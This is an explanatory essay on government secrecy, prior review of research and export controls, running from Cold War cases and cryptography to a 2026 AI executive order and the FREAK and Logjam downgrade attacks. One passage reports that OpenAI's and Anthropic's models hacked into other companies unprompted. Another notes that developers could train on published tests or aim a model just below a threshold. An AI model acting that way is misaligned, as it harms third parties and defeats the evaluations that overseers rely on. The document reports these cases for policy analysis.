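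After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson was able to take a team to the city. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden notes and tissue from 42 autopsies. The tissue showed bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, a sign that the victims had breathed in the spores. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist on the team, interviewed relatives to find out where each victim had lived and worked. Most of the victims' daytime locations fell in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown steadily in that direction on Monday 2 April. Meselson and colleagues concluded in *Science* in 1994 that the laboratory had released a cloud of spores that day, probably weighing less than a gram.

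Both sides of the argument about secrecy can cite Sverdlovsk. The American agencies were right about the laboratory more than a decade before the best-known independent scientist was, because he had relied on what Soviet officials chose to show him. But it took the hidden autopsies and the map to settle the question for everyone else. The Soviet Union had no free press or independent courts, so the plutonium injections are the closer comparison for American policy. In that case, a civilian agency in a democracy hid misconduct for 24 years with an ordinary classification stamp.

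### Whether the secrets stayed secret

The Manhattan Project failed to keep the design of the plutonium bomb from the Soviet Union, the country it most wanted to exclude. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on information from the laboratory. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American design in August 1949. Weeks earlier, the CIA had given mid-1953 as the most probable date. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, thinks that without the spies the test would have come two or three years later, in 1951 or 1952.

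American codebreakers identified Fuchs and Hall by reading old Soviet telegrams, in a project called Venona. Moscow learned of the project from its agents by about 1949. The US government nevertheless kept Venona secret from the American public until 1995. Prosecutors could not use the telegrams in court, so Hall never faced trial. Americans argued about Soviet espionage for decades without the best evidence.

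The hydrogen bomb's design stayed secret longer. In 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out how to use radiation from a fission bomb to compress a second stage of fusion fuel. The Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested two-stage weapons by 1968. The idea was still secret from the American public in 1979, when the U.S. government went to court to keep it that way.

Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot with little scientific training, had pieced together the design of the hydrogen bomb from encyclopaedias, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy stifled debate about nuclear weapons. When *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to print his article, the government asked a federal court to stop it, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data whether or not Morland had ever seen a classified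 document. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March 1979. He thought that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only restrict the magazine for a while.

The government's case weakened over the next six months. A researcher found a weapons report with similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where officials had released it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, set out the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* printed it. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. The appeals court never ruled on whether the government can forbid citizens to publish ideas they have worked out for themselves,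 so the question remains open.

No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the help of the article. A state needs a working fission bomb, fissile material and a large industry before a general idea of the design is of much use. That makes the injunction look pointless in hindsight, but it also suggests that secrecy was never the main obstacle to proliferation. A government experiment in the 1960s supports this conclusion. Three young physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, without access to secrets, designed a credible fission bomb from published sources in about three years. Secrecy protects details, such as dimensions and manufacturing methods, better than it protects principles.

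AI is a mixed case by this measure. A file of model weights is all detail, and nobody can reconstruct it from journal articles. Training methods are closer to principles, and several companies often arrive at similar ones. A thief with the weights would need far less equipment than a thief with a bomb design, but would still need many chips. So the nuclear record gives some support for guarding weights and much less for classifying research ideas.

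### Secrecy as a form of regulation

In 1994 Congress created a commission on government secrecy. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat from New York, chaired it, and Larry Combest, a Republican congressman, was his deputy. Their unanimous report of March 1997 described secrecy as a form of regulation that governs what citizens may know rather than what they may do. Citizens can read ordinary rules, but they cannot find out how much the government regulates through secrecy or what those rules contain.

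Secrets pile up partly because classifying a document involves fewer checks than writing an ordinary rule. An American agency that writes a rule usually has to publish a draft, answer comments and defend itself in court. An official who classifies a document has to do none of this. Officials may lose their careers for releasing something harmful but face no penalty for withholding something harmless. Agencies also treat secrets as assets to trade with one another or hold back. In 1995, officials made nearly 400,000 Top Secret designations. Only about 22,000 were new decisions, and the rest came from people carrying an earlier marking over to a new document.

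The commission argued that too much classification endangers the real secrets, because people who handle masses of trivial ones stop taking the markings seriously. It proposed to keep the classification system, but wanted Congress to put it into law and make officials weigh the public's interest in a document against the harm of releasing it. Congress never did so, and outside the nuclear field classification still rests largely on presidential orders.

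### The classified test in Executive Order 14409

Moynihan's commission described secrecy in general as a form of regulation. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 fits that description more literally, because a secret test determines which AI models the government reviews.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sixty days to build a classified "benchmarking process" for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set the threshold for covered frontier models. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

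A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Nobody outside the process knows which tasks the government chose, but public benchmarks give an idea of what such a test may involve. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of possible steps the model completes, from crashing the engine to running its own code on the machine. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing centre in the Commerce Department, ran the benchmark on several models last summer. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41 per cent and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight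 model, 21 per cent.

Once a model qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The public may therefore wait longer than the month that news reports often describe. Early access is meant to let companies that run critical infrastructure use a powerful model to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers get a similar one. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get better defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Hospitals like those that WannaCry disrupted in 2017 could benefit a good deal.

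All this is formally voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes several weaknesses in the scheme. Developers can decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The report also warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems creates a target for attackers. The NSA's loss of EternalBlue gives that warning some weight.

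### The unpublished framework

The order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the voluntary framework, which tells developers how to take part. Many observers therefore expected to read the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and the administration finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. An official said the administration had no duty to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

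On 4 August White House staff took invited companies through the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. This appears looser than the order, under which the NSA director applies a threshold of cyber capability. During the review the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several parts of the administration would take part. The government encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product.

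The framework excludes open-weight models and does not restrict them after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who says the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, because it depends on companies wanting good relations with Washington. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable at cyber operations as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. If that pattern holds, an ability that the government quietly examines in a closed American model may be available for anyone to download within months.

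The secrecy also makes a voluntary scheme harder to join. People in the industry told Semafor, a news site, that they worry firms that missed the briefings may stay away because they do not know what they would be agreeing to. In September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs, because smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An allied government that wants to test an American model before release would need to know whether the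 framework allows the company to share it.

### What happened to CAISI's reports

Until 2026 CAISI was the main point of contact for AI companies that wanted the government to test their models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has no intelligence role. CAISI's position weakened that spring. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

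On 9 June, a week after the executive order, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who reviews the models and how much the public sees. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that good public research helps American developers too.

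CAISI soon resumed publishing. Its report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and the same month it published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British government's AI Security Institute. It also reported on a later Chinese model, GLM-5.3, after its release in August. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. Its remit, as given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes leading unclassified evaluations of both American and foreign systems.

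However, all the model assessments NIST has listed since June concern Chinese models. This pattern predates the June instruction. CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published joint tests of American models in late 2024, but the evaluations NIST lists from 2025 and the spring of 2026 were of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Congressional Research Service also notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The instruction therefore seems mostly to have confirmed an existing practice of not publishing assessments of American models. The new reports include American models only for comparison with the Chinese ones. Outsiders can learn how well Mythos Preview attacks a browser, but not whether the government thinks it was safe to release.

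### The objections and the case for a secret test

Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects mainly that the process provides no way to correct errors. When the government judges a drug, a car or a factory permit, it publishes its criteria, asks for comments and keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The AI order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that many people who need the results, such as security staff at infrastructure companies, will not see them. She also doubts that foreign governments will trust a model because the NSA has approved it. Congress retains some oversight because it can call for classified briefings, but members who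 learn something troubling in one cannot easily tell the public. The few politicians who knew about the atomic bomb in 1944 were in a similar position.

Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article on de facto licensing, is more worried about abuse. He argues that after the June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a company can hardly treat the government's requests as optional. With no published criteria, a president could hold back one company's model and clear the model of a rival in which his family had invested, and nobody outside would know. Conner offers no evidence that this has happened, and he allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that the public cannot tell a legitimate decision from a corrupt one, which was also true of the AEC's decisions on the plutonium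 papers.

Defenders of classification have a good argument for keeping the test itself secret. As Hickok acknowledges, an adversary who could read the benchmark might work out which kinds of attack the government can and cannot detect. Developers could also train their models on the published tasks and get a misleading score, or aim to finish just below the threshold. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 support keeping test questions private. Z.ai, the model's maker, placed it between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself.

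Yet CAISI dealt with the problem by keeping the questions of several tests private while publishing a description of each test, the scores, the margins of error and the settings it had used. Readers can see roughly what CAISI measured, rerun the public tests and dispute the conclusions. The NSA could do something similar with a covered model, perhaps after a delay if a result pointed to unrepaired flaws.

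The argument that publication would help adversaries is even weaker for the framework. An attacker would learn little about gaps in the benchmark from rules on confidentiality, who may see a model and how the government chooses partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision to withhold them "baffling". Publication might help an attacker a little if the document describes how the government protects the models it holds, but officials could leave those pages out.

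The public also needs to know what the tests leave out. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later reported three similar incidents with its own models. The executive order concerns what a model can do in cyber operations. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government's reviewers also check what a model does when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

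## Reviewing research before publication

Classification mostly covers information that the government owns or controls. A university or company can make a dangerous discovery without any official hearing of it, so a government that wants to stop publication needs to see the work first. Under prior review, researchers submit a manuscript, patent application or result, and officials decide whether to release it, ask for cuts or withhold it. Some reviews are required by law, while others are conditions of a grant or are voluntary.

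Even when holding back research works, it prevents other scientists from checking or building on the result. A delay is justified only if it meets three conditions. The finding must be dangerous. Other people must be unlikely to make it soon, since otherwise secrecy protects very little. And somebody must use the time to prepare, for example by replacing equipment or making a vaccine, because without preparation the delay only postpones the harm.

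### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. By 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had realised that the recipient might instead publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. Ellis could not find the mathematics to make this work, but his colleague Clifford Cocks did in 1973. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line.

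Cocks relied on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. The version now in use can be shown with tiny numbers. The recipient picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves the original 4. The exponent 7 is secret, and working it out requires knowing the two primes. The products in common use have more than 600 digits, which makes them far harder to factor than 33.

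GCHQ kept this secret, though it told the NSA, and made little practical use of it. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea along with Williamson's method. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT announced Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials. None of them knew about the British work. The methods had stayed secret for between two and seven years, and GCHQ did not acknowledge its work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. As far as anyone knows, no other foreign government got the methods from GCHQ, but the secrecy became irrelevant once outsiders published the same ideas. By then Britain had not built an industry on the discovery or prepared for others to make it.

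### The NSA and the academics

According to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014), the agency "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified", even though it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material. In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, received a letter from a member, Joseph Meyer, warning that publishing work on cryptography might break the arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, later cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

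Hellman and two of his students had papers to present at an IEEE symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer thought they could legally go ahead, but he told Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him if he lost. He also advised that the students not speak, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. Hellman gave the talks while the students stood on the stage, and nobody prosecuted them.

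The NSA had stronger legal authority over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office screens new applications and sends sensitive ones to a defence agency. If the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office issues a secrecy order. The inventor then gets no patent and can be fined or imprisoned for describing the invention to anyone. An order lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it. Nestor (2026) points out in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the list of sensitive subjects is classified. The last readable version dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can claim compensation, though a House committee concluded in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real".

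George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977 and received a secrecy order six months later. Mitchel Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the order threatened him with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, gave no reason and did not mention an appeal. The same month, Carl Nicolai and his partners received an order covering their voice scrambler, a device for CB radios and telephones that would have cost about $100. According to Time, they had already refused the NSA's offers of research contracts and then consulting work.

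*Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an NSA document showing that the agency's staff disagreed about the scrambler. The research staff and the people who protected American communications both opposed an order. One of them argued that the techniques were well known and that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations staff wanted the order, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. If the techniques were already well known, the order on Nicolai could not have kept them from a competent foreign government.

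At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures that Steven Aftergood published in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. *Your patent sucks*, a video on the subject, puts the total for fiscal 2025 at 6,543. Most orders cover the work of government employees and contractors. Only 18 of the new orders in 2025 went to private inventors.

The best evidence on the effects of patent secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office issued them on more than 11,000 applications, then cancelled them together when the war ended. Daniel Gross, in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that the orders apparently kept sensitive technology out of public view. But they also held back later inventions that would have built on the secret ones, and affected companies shifted their patenting into other fields until at least 1960.

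### Voluntary review

Inman wanted a law to restrict cryptographic research, much like the one on atomic secrets, but he found no support in Congress or the Carter administration, so he turned to voluntary review. In 1980 the American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included academics and the NSA's general counsel. The group recommended that authors send manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but could publish whatever the outcome. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one.

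By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. This control was mild, and Wallerstein explains that it was workable because the field had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and because the NSA understood the subject. AI research is far larger, with a single major conference now receiving more than 20,000 submissions a year.

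The NSA still worried, with reason, that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Reviewers may be least able to recognise the most important discoveries. The agency had earlier reviewed and approved the grant application that paid for Rivest's work on RSA. According to its internal history, the proposal was so general that nobody spotted the threat.

The NSA had stronger reasons for caution than its critics usually acknowledged. It was designing codes to last until 2030, and some American cipher machines dated from soon after the Second World War. A published advance could therefore shorten the useful life of equipment that would take years to replace. Foreign governments might also adopt codes that the agency could not break. Hellman replied that businesses were starting to depend on computers, and that leaving them without good encryption was itself a threat to national security.

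Both sides' fears had some basis, but Hellman's forecast proved more accurate. Inman later said that foreign users took up the new methods more slowly than he had expected, so intelligence suffered less damage than he had expected. He also said that if he could decide again, he would ask how quickly the academics could make encryption available to protect American companies. The review scheme ran for about a decade and collapsed as the uses of cryptography multiplied. By then the NSA could influence the field more quietly through research grants and government encryption standards.

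### The Corson report and NSDD-189

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through universities. The National Academies asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to examine the problem. In its 1982 report, the panel accepted that the United States had lost a substantial amount of technology, but found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the loss. The panel recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and classifying work where secrecy was clearly necessary.

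Between these it allowed for a small grey area. Research belonged there only if the field was moving quickly from science to application, the work had identifiable military uses, the Soviet Union would gain a significant near-term benefit, and the United States was the only source or any others were friendly countries that guarded the knowledge equally well. Researchers doing such work under government contract would send their papers to the sponsoring agency, which would have 60 days to suggest changes but no right to impose them. The requirement about other sources is the important one here, because it would have excluded Nicolai's scrambler from the grey area and because officials would have to check what everyone else knows before deciding what to suppress.

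President Reagan adopted much of this approach in September 1985 in a directive, NSDD-189. Under the directive, federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should use classification. Fundamental research means basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish. An agency therefore has to classify a project or leave it open, instead of attaching vague conditions to open work. The directive leaves existing statutes in place, including the Invention Secrecy Act and the limits on exporting encryption. It also gives little protection to the leading AI companies, because they pay for their own research and keep much of it proprietary.

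### The bird flu papers

The test is harder to apply to biology, where a mistake could start a pandemic. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In 2011 two teams with American public funding, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. They reported laboratory versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a substitute for people.

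In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, asked the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the work. The board could only advise. The journals held the papers while the government looked for a way to give the full text to scientists and health officials who needed it. Flu researchers also agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, and later extended the pause to about a year.

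In March 2012 the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and by twelve to six to publish Fouchier's. Most members now thought that the papers would not enable immediate misuse and that the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild. Export rules and freedom of information law had also complicated the plan for selective sharing. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce this result. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

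The board had good reason to think the work dangerous. It was much less clear that secrecy could contain it, since two teams had succeeded at about the same time and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. Still, officials used the delay. The day before the board voted, the US government issued a policy requiring agencies to identify risky experiments among the projects they fund. That may have been more useful than cutting a few pages from the papers, because by the time a reviewer sees a manuscript, the virus is already in a lab and could escape. Nobody is known to have misused the papers since, but the harm the board feared was always unlikely in any one year, so this does not prove that its first recommendation was wrong.

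### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 the NSA was again in a dispute about cryptography, this time over discoveries made with AI. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, and that the administration asked them to pause. It is unclear whether all of them did. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises a *New York Times* account in which the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA has disputed reports of such a request.

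In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

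The case for delay is stronger here than it was in 1977. Engineers can repair an ordinary software flaw in days, but replacing a widely used form of encryption means changing browsers, bank systems and rarely updated equipment. Until they finish, anyone could use a published method to attack systems that still rely on the old encryption. There is also a case for pausing the research itself, because nobody can steal a result that does not exist. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might take the work, and the companies are responsible for their own security. OpenAI seems to have shared some of this concern. Its chief research officer reportedly told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on problems that could break cryptography, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

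This time people are using the delay. On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can count on mathematical discoveries staying within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a stake in the outcome because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the evidence supports her. An American pause would not bind a Chinese laboratory, and two companies found weaknesses independently within months, much as Stanford and MIT repeated GCHQ's work within a few years.

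A pause could also leave defenders unaware of flaws in the replacement standards. On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. Goldwasser says the new attack would need quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use. People have that reassurance only because somebody tried the attack and published the result. If researchers had stopped all such work, the world would be moving to standards that nobody had tested with the best available tools.

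Withholding the methods for a limited time meets the three conditions fairly well, as long as the move to new encryption continues. A general halt to research does not, although a short pause on one especially dangerous line of work might. Secrecy about the findings still makes preparation harder. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies named no algorithm. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. A bank that cannot replace all its encryption at once has little information about which parts to replace first.

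As with EternalBlue, the NSA could gain from keeping a weakness unpublished, so its advice is hard to judge. Its public call to replace vulnerable encryption is evidence against that motive, since replacing the encryption would make the weakness useless. But outsiders cannot check what else it has asked for. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. Under the 1980s scheme, a cryptographer who thought the NSA was wrong could take the case to five reviewers and then publish anyway. Nobody has described a similar right of appeal for the AI companies.

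## Licences and export controls

Unlike the cryptographers in the NSA's voluntary scheme, an exporter who needs a licence cannot go ahead over the government's objections. Sending the product abroad, or in some cases explaining it to a foreign colleague within the country, is illegal until the government agrees, so officials can block either by refusing or by not answering. In June 2026 the US government used this power to take Anthropic's two newest models offline.

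### How a licence works

The United States has two main licensing systems. The State Department controls exports of weapons and other military items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and its rules are usually looser. An exporter first checks whether the product matches an entry on a control list, which may specify technical details such as the speed of a chip or the precision of a machine tool. The exporter then considers the destination, the customer and the likely use. For example, a tool that can be exported to Canada without a licence may need one for Pakistan. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy on applications, and disputes between them go to senior committees and in principle to the president.

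The lists cover knowledge as well as goods. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, explains that "technology" in these rules means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a blueprint or technical advice. Basic scientific research and information in the public domain are generally exempt. Governments also have catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted items destined for a forbidden use such as a chemical weapon. BIS can impose such a control on one company by notifying it in an "is informed" letter that a certain transaction now needs a licence. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that these letters take effect immediately, without public notice or comment, and that BIS had earlier used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

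Under American law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can be a "deemed export" to that person's country. If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, their employer may need a licence. The rule exempts permanent residents, but many researchers in American laboratories are on temporary visas.

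Companies have little chance of overturning a decision. Congress exempted export controls from most of the court review that applies to other agency decisions. A company that BIS turns down can appeal within the Commerce Department. To win in court, it generally has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

### Encryption as a munition

Until 1996 the Munitions List, which covers tanks and missiles, also covered strong encryption. The State Department issued the export licences, largely on the NSA's advice. American companies dominated the software market, and the NSA feared that strong encryption in their ordinary products would soon make much of the world's traffic unreadable.

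In 1992 the software industry and the government reached a compromise that gave companies quick export approval for products with secret keys of up to 40 bits and RSA keys of up to 512 bits. Netscape therefore produced two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for foreigners.

The first of these limits applied to symmetric encryption, in which the same key locks and unlocks a message. A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys, and each extra bit doubles the time needed to try them all. A computer that tests a billion keys a second could try all 1.1 trillion or so 40-bit keys in about 18 minutes. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys of 128 bits, and the same computer would need about 10²² years to try them all, several hundred billion times the age of the universe.

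RSA keys have to be longer because an attacker factors the published number instead of trying keys one by one, and known factoring methods are much faster than guessing. A 512-bit number has about 155 digits. Nobody had publicly factored an RSA number that large when the government set the limit, but an international team did it in 1999, in about seven months.

The 40-bit limit failed much sooner. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message from Netscape's export version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

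By then anyone who wanted strong encryption could buy it elsewhere. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. The controls clearly did not keep strong encryption from foreign governments or well-organised criminals. But the NSA could still succeed if most people never replaced the weak encryption that came with their software, because most foreign traffic would then stay readable. Through the 1990s much of it probably did. Only the agency knows how much useful intelligence it got as a result.

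### FREAK and Logjam

When a browser connects to a secure website, the browser and the server first select an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s engineers added weak "export" methods so that American servers could work with browsers sold abroad. The US government dropped its limits on exported encryption in 2000, but the weak methods stayed in the software. A few old browsers might still need them, and they seemed harmless because two modern computers would always select a stronger one.

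In March 2015 researchers from the French institute INRIA, Microsoft and other institutions announced FREAK, an attack that made modern browsers use weak, export-grade encryption. The attacker has to control part of the network between the browser and the website, such as a café's wireless router. When the browser requests strong encryption, the attacker replaces the request with one for export-grade RSA. A server that still supports this method answers with a 512-bit key. The browser should reject the key because it didn't request one, but a bug in Apple's Safari, Android's built-in browser and several other programs caused them to accept it. Once the attacker has factored the 512-bit number, he can read and change everything sent between the browser and the website.

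Factoring one of these numbers in 2015 took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing time. This was too slow to do during a live connection, but many servers created one weak key when they started up and reused it until they were restarted, so an attacker could factor it in advance. In the researchers' scans, 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted the weak method, as did 9.6 per cent of the million most popular websites. The NSA's public website was also vulnerable, and the researchers used it for their demonstration.

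Logjam, which an overlapping group of researchers announced that May, attacked the Diffie-Hellman method for agreeing on a secret key. In this method, two computers use the same large prime number, which can be public, and each chooses a secret number of its own. To find the key, an eavesdropper has to solve a hard problem called a discrete logarithm. The attacker again replaced the browser's request with one for the export version, which used a 512-bit prime. This time the fault was in the protocol itself. The server signed the numbers it sent but not the choice of method, so the browser could not detect the change. All the major browsers were vulnerable.

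Most of the work in solving a discrete logarithm depends only on the prime, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same one. The researchers spent a week on calculations for that prime and could then break an individual connection in about a minute. About 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. A third attack, DROWN, followed in 2016. It exploited an even older protocol that also included export-grade encryption, and about a third of secure web servers were vulnerable to it.

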